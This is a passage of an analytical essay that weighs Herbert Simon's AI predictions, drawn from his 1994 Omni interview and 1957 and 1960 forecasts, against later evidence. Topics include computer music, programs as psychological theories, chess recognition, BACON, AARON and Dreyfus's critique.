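Simon told Stewart that he had played records of both pieces to "several professional musicians" without identifying the music, and that they found it aesthetically interesting. He denied that this was subjective, reasonably, since whether musicians call a piece interesting is a matter of fact even if people disagree with them. Hiding the music's origin was also sensible, because knowing it was a computer's work might have biased listeners for or against it.

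Even so, it was a very informal test. Simon did not say who the musicians were, how many he asked or when. He mentioned no human compositions played for comparison, and without those it is impossible to know how much "interesting" meant, since a polite musician might say it about almost any unfamiliar modern piece. A 1997 test at the University of Oregon was better designed in this respect. Listeners heard one piece by Bach, one in Bach's style by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by EMI, David Cope's composing program. They took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's.

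"I didn't say it had to be great music," Simon told Stewart. That is true, but in 1957 he said critics would accept it as having "considerable aesthetic value", and in 1994 he cited no critic. A few favourable private opinions from musicians cannot fulfill that forecast, and Hiller and Isaacson themselves described the *Suite* much more modestly, as a set of experiments. The 1994 wording is easily satisfied, but only because the ILLIAC's music had already met it in 1957, by Simon's own account in the speech.

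### Programs as psychological theories

Simon's claim about psychology rests on the idea that a computer program can be a theory. In physics, a theory often consists of equations that give the next state of a system from its present one. A program can similarly specify what someone solving a problem will do next, given what they know and want. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein called the idea of the mind as a computer a metaphor, Simon objected. He wrote to them that programs simulating human thought had "the same claim to be treated as theories" as the differential equations of physics.

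Such theories make predictions that can be wrong. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then compared what they said with a record of the program's steps. In 1961 they found a partial match for GPS and, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, called GPS "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. EPAM, a program that simulated learning and memory, could do only one thing at a time. It therefore implied that the amount people learn should be roughly proportional to the time they spend, which an experiment can check.

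Simon's evidence in *Omni* was that GPS was "widely accepted as are a number of others". But the prediction was about most theories in psychology, and a few well-regarded programs could not make up most of them. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that Newell turned increasingly to the limitations that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

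Nobody seems to have counted the theories in psychology in 1967, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein found strong signs that few were written as programs. They read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller, a supporter of the new approach, had helped to found. The reports from the 1960s mentioned few papers or symposia on computer simulation, and as late as 1969 the center had run no simulations of thinking. The center used its computer to run experiments. In 1965–66 the machine was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance.

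Simon's approach fared little better in his own department. From about 1961 he, Newell and a colleague had a federal grant for computer simulation, and they tried to interest the younger psychologists in the work. Simon recalled that most "did not become believers" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared. Behaviourism explained conduct by stimulus and response, without reference to the mental processes that Simon's programs were meant to simulate. In 1979 he estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie Mellon doing the new kind of psychology had probably doubled or tripled since about 1973, well after his deadline.

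In letters and emails about a 1996 paper by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon described his colleagues' reluctance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that psychologists accepted the computer as a model of the mind only after they were used to working with computers themselves, and Simon called this explanation for the slow uptake "convincing". His view is very hard to reconcile with what he told *Omni* around the same time. If psychologists were slow to adopt the idea even at Carnegie Mellon, the word "most" was more than a minor problem. The prediction clearly failed as he worded it in 1994.

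The 1957 wording is broader, because it also covers theories that consist of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". In 1960 Miller and two colleagues published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which was so close to Newell and Simon's work that the pair accused them of stealing their ideas. Its theory was stated in words, but would presumably qualify. In 1973 Newell, who had shared the 1957 forecast, complained that psychologists mostly explained things with pairs of opposites, such as nature and nurture or serial and parallel processing. His complaint is good evidence that most theories were still not programs six years after the deadline. Yet a claim that the mind works serially is arguably a qualitative statement about a program. If that is enough, almost any theory that divides thinking into steps would count, and the forecast could hardly fail.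 It did fail on any stricter reading, since much of the psychology of 1967 had nothing to do with programs of any kind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also judge the prediction unfulfilled.

The idea did spread once personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s, and much of the field began to describe thinking as computation. Many of the later models, however, were neural networks, which psychologists took up in the 1980s. These learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, whereas Simon's models followed rules for handling symbols. Simon doubted their prospects, but a neural network that simulates human behaviour is still a theory in the form of a computer program. As with chess, his forecast gained support from a method he had not favoured. Neuroscience gives it less support, because many of its theories explain behaviour by brain regions, cells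 and chemicals, and researchers often state them without a program.

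## Machine thinking and what Simon expected of computers

Simon's view that a program can be a theory of the mind led him to the stronger claim that a computer running such a program is thinking. "My computers think all the time," he told Stewart, adding that they had done so since 1955. That date is slightly early by his own standard, because no computer ran the Logic Theorist until August 1956.

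Simon argued that computers can think because they can do many of the things people do when they say they are thinking. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reports a talk in which Simon proposed a test for thinking. He would give a person a problem to solve to find out whether the person was thinking, and he thought the same test would work for a computer.

That test measures only results, so a machine that solved problems by brute force would pass it. Simon also made the narrower claim that some programs solve problems by the same "tricks of search and selection" as people. Researchers can check that claim by comparing a program's steps with a person's. The broader claim depends on what counts as thinking.

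Stewart suggested that underneath its symbols a computer is just crunching numbers. Simon raised his voice and replied that a computer contains electromagnetic fields, just as a brain contains neurons, and that either can represent words, numbers or pictures. This is a good answer to Stewart, but it does not show that thinking is only problem solving. Someone who believes that thinking also requires conscious experience could accept everything Simon said about his programs and still deny that they think.

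### Recognition and the chess masters

Simon was "betting" that just two processes, selective search and recognition, underlie human thought. He explained how these could be enough by describing an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated only because it keeps meeting twigs and small dunes, and its responses to them are simple. Simon thought an expert's behaviour is likewise complicated because the expert's surroundings and stored knowledge are.

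Simon's best evidence for recognition was an experiment with his colleague Bill Chase. They showed chess players a position from about the twentieth move of a well-played game for five seconds, then asked them to reproduce it. By Simon's account, a grandmaster placed 24 or 25 pieces correctly and a weekend player six or seven. When they put the same 25 pieces on the board at random, the weekend player still placed six or seven, and the grandmaster placed at most one more. Grandmasters therefore remember familiar groups of pieces, and do not have unusually good memories for pieces in general. Simon thought that recognizing a group also brings to mind what to do about it, as a doctor who recognizes a symptom thinks of the disease. He used this to explain how a grandmaster can play 50 weak opponents at once, spending a few seconds on each board, and win 48 of the games.

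Simon also used recognition to answer an objection that Dreyfus raised in 1965. Dreyfus quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then worked through the possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player could not have noticed the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He concluded that players "zero in" on part of the board through a vague awareness of the whole, and that this process was different in kind from search.

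Simon told Stewart about a small program that did something similar. A Russian psychologist had found that within five seconds, grandmasters look at all the important squares of a position and almost none of the others. Simon's program started with the biggest piece near the centre, moved to a piece which that one attacked or defended, and repeated this from there. It soon covered the important squares and skipped the rest.

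The Chase experiment is strong evidence about people, but it does not by itself show whether a computer can think. The eye-movement program is relevant to that question, although finding the important squares is much easier than finding a good move. Dreyfus was right that skilled players rely on something other than step-by-step search, but he was wrong to think digital computers could not do the same. AlphaZero later showed that they could, though not with rules like Simon's.

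### BACON and AARON

BACON, a program Simon worked on in the 1970s, searched for laws in numerical data. Its most famous success was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit. The program used two heuristics. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. It stopped when it found a quantity that stayed constant.

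The table follows these steps for three planets, with distances measured in multiples of the Earth's and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them and gets D²/P. (Simon described this step to Stewart as "dividing the distance again", but under his own rule it is a multiplication.) D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those too and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's law. BACON found it in about 59 seconds, while Kepler, according to Simon, took ten years.

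BACON could also introduce new concepts. Given only the accelerations of pairs of bodies acting on each other, it found that the ratio of the two accelerations was constant for each pair. To explain this, it assigned each body a new property, which physicists call inertial mass. Simon told Stewart that such examples "get rid of these genius theories" of discovery.

The obvious objection is that Simon and his colleagues had already solved much of the problem by giving BACON the right data. The program received two columns of numbers that were known to be related, so it did not have to determine that distance and period were worth comparing, or that the planets should obey a common law.

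Simon did not discuss this in *Omni*, but his short 1995 paper *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* suggests how he would have replied. He wrote that programs such as BACON had the same initial conditions as the original discoverer. Kepler, too, already had the distances and periods. Simon also cited an experiment in which four of 14 college students found Kepler's law from his data without being told what the numbers were.

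The students' success supports Simon's view that finding the formula takes no special gift. But it also supports the objection, because if ordinary students can find the formula once they have the right two columns, the hard part of Kepler's ten years may have come earlier. Simon partly concedes this in his paper, which describes discovery as a search through several kinds of possibility, including observations, hypotheses and ways of representing the problem, and says that major discoveries often have to wait for a new representation or instrument. In the Kepler case, BACON searched only for a formula. Simon counted new discoveries by programs as a separate kind of evidence, which he called "all too rare".

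The English painter Harold Cohen wrote the drawing program AARON to understand how he himself painted. Simon had its drawings on the walls of his house and office. Cohen gave the program rules, such as not to leave too much open space or spread objects too evenly, and a small random element kept it from repeating itself. Simon did not claim its work was great art, but he said that AARON and BACON had automated creativity.

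AARON is the weaker of the two cases. Simon himself pointed out that human artists have to learn for themselves what Cohen had told the program. He said the interesting question was what a computer must know for its drawings to affect viewers as human drawings do, but he described no test of whether AARON's drawings had that effect. He offered only his own admiration and a chance for Stewart to look at the pictures.

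### Forecasts without dates

Apart from chess, Simon gave Stewart no dates for what he said about the future of computers, and most of it concerned what they could do in principle. None of it can therefore be proved wrong by a deadline passing, as his 1957 forecasts could.

Simon's broadest claim was that he knew of no limits on machine intelligence that did not also apply to people, though he said experiments would have to settle the question. In 1983 he had similarly said that there were "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. He also expected computers to spread much faster in white-collar and executive work than in manual work, because he thought a college professor was easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. That forecast has held up well, since AI systems in 2026 can prove theorems that had defeated professors for decades, while people still operate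 most bulldozers.

Simon's forecast about insight involved the mutilated checkerboard problem. A checkerboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two squares. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares, but 31 dominoes cannot cover them. Each domino covers one red and one black square, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

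Simon said that people who try the puzzle usually get frustrated until they notice that the two squares left over are always the same colour. He thought researchers knew how to write a program that would "probably" solve it by looking for anything that happened on every attempt and restating the problem in those terms. The puzzle is no longer a useful test, because the solution is in many books that language models learn from. The proofs of 2026 are better evidence that machines can find a helpful way to restate a problem.

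Stewart then asked whether a program could have come up with bounded rationality. Simon answered, testily, that it could in principle, but that he could not write such a program "this month". This claim is still harder to judge than the mathematics. Simon's idea grew out of a study he made at 19 of how Milwaukee's city government made budget decisions, such as whether to plant trees or hire a recreation director. Nobody had given him a problem or a table of data. A program would have had to identify the officials' behaviour as worth explaining, the part of discovery that BACON skipped.

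Simon expected that a computer could respond as emotional people do, "at a crude level". His example was PARRY, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's model of a paranoid patient. Certain words in its memory were linked to fear or anger, so some topics could make its replies hostile or stop them altogether. Chatbots in 2026 imitate emotion far more convincingly than PARRY did. Stewart also asked whether simulating an emotion is the same as having one, and Simon found that "hard to decide", as it still is.

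### The proviso about programming

Stewart asked Simon whether there were any decisions he would never leave to a computer, even an advanced one. Simon said there were none, "provided I know how the computer is programmed."

Nobody knows this about the leading AI systems of 2026 in the sense Simon seems to have meant. They are neural networks, and training sets their billions of connection strengths. Researchers can examine parts of a trained system, but nobody wrote the rules it follows or can read them in full, so Simon's answer, taken literally, does not cover such systems.

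Simon had already seen part of the difficulty in the 1983 talk, when he said that someone who writes a program capable of learning need not know what it will learn or how it will solve problems. He was arguing that computers can be creative, but his point also implies that knowing how a computer is programmed may not reveal how it will decide.

Simon did not always insist on his proviso. He said that when he flew into New York's LaGuardia airport in bad weather, he used to hope a human pilot was landing the plane, but now hoped a computer was, because computers had become more reliable at it. He was relying on their record and did not suggest that he had studied the software. Automatic landing is now routine in poor visibility, with pilots supervising.

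The difference between the two standards matters for Stewart's next question, whether Simon would let a computer be the jury in a criminal trial. Simon thought a computer could judge guilt more accurately than people. As evidence, he said that test scores and school grades predicted how students would do at Carnegie Mellon better than interviews did. A university can check such predictions against its students' later results, but a court usually has no independent way to find out who was really guilty, so a computer juror could not easily build up a record like that of a landing system. That makes it more important to know how the computer reasons, and Simon said he would want to know what it knew, what it took into account and how it weighed evidence. A juror built on a neural network could not yet meet that condition.

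### The "disappointing record"

Simon told Stewart that Dreyfus had begun spreading the myth of AI's disappointing record "back in the Seventies", but Dreyfus had already made the charge in his 1965 RAND paper, under the heading "Signs of stagnation". He described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

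Dreyfus's strongest example was translation. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many expected a working translator soon. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research. The work mostly showed how complicated language was, and one of the pioneers called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim". Dreyfus also traced predictions of a machine that could read any printed page. One researcher expected it in about two years in 1957, and another gave it five years in 1959, but in 1963 there was still no prospect of a versatile reader.

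Dreyfus thought the difficulties might show that researchers were on the wrong path altogether. By their definition of progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. (Simon remembered this image in *Omni* but credited it to Richard Bellman.)

Papert answered in January 1968 that AI had not stagnated and that Dreyfus had missed most of the recent work because he relied almost entirely on early papers, many from a single anthology. Papert compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aircraft while later engineers worked on narrow technical problems. He argued that the same change in AI could look like a loss of momentum to an outsider. He also said that customers could now buy several dozen kinds of print readers and that the remaining obstacle was cost.

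Papert's best argument was about computing power. He wrote that even if the programs of the 1960s had failed because their tasks were too much for the computers, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Later progress in chess, translation and pattern recognition depended heavily on such increases. The aviation comparison is less convincing, because almost any lack of visible results could be explained as a sign of maturity. Papert also did little to rebut the example of translation. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for the research.

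Simon's defence in 1994 was weaker than Papert's. He said that the amount of published research showed the field had been "progressing very nicely" for 35 years, but researchers can publish a great deal while making little headway. He also compared AI with physics, which he said had great years in 1900, 1905, 1913 and 1925 and "mostly confusion in between". The comparison is a fair reason not to write off a field during a bad decade, but it gives little reason to deny that the decade was bad.

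In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the early forecasts and found partial support for both sides. Enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and most researchers then became much more cautious. But historians disagree about how bad the following years were, and one, Nils Nilsson, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Muehlhauser also found that later writers had exaggerated some of the early hype. For example, a notorious forecast of human-level AI within eight years came from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Marvin Minsky, who denied saying it.

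Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's paper to be poor, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Digital computers now translate well and read almost any printed page, so Dreyfus's conclusion is false as he worded it. But they do so with neural networks, which supports his complaint about the methods. Simon correctly predicted what computers would be able to do, but he was mostly wrong about the methods they would use.

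### The forecasts Simon left out

When Stewart asked about rosy predictions, Simon did not mention either of his two broadest forecasts. The first was his claim in the 1957 speech that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser is unsure exactly what Simon meant, but thinks he seemed to expect very general AI within a few decades. General-purpose AI systems now attempt almost any problem people can put into words. That is close to what Simon described, but it took nearly seventy years.

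The second forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which fits, since an edition of the book came out that year as *The New Science of Management Decision*. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980.

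The sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if the other party is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. But under comparative advantage, people could keep a job that machines were also able to do. Simon distinguished what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what people would still do "economically". His forecast of what machines would be able to do was badly wrong, since even in 2026 no machine can do everything a plumber or a nurse does.

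Simon's economic predictions were much better. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thought that the predictions in another of Simon's 1960 essays, about what companies would look like in 1985, had held up "remarkably well". Simon listed people's greatest remaining advantages over machines there as flexible problem solving, the use of their senses and hands, and the ability to walk over rough ground. Machines have since made much more progress on flexible problem solving than on the other two.

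Simon does not seem to have returned to the twenty-year forecast in print. He came closest in the 1983 talk, three years after the forecast's deadline, when he said that robotics had been "oversold a little bit" in the short run, without saying by whom.
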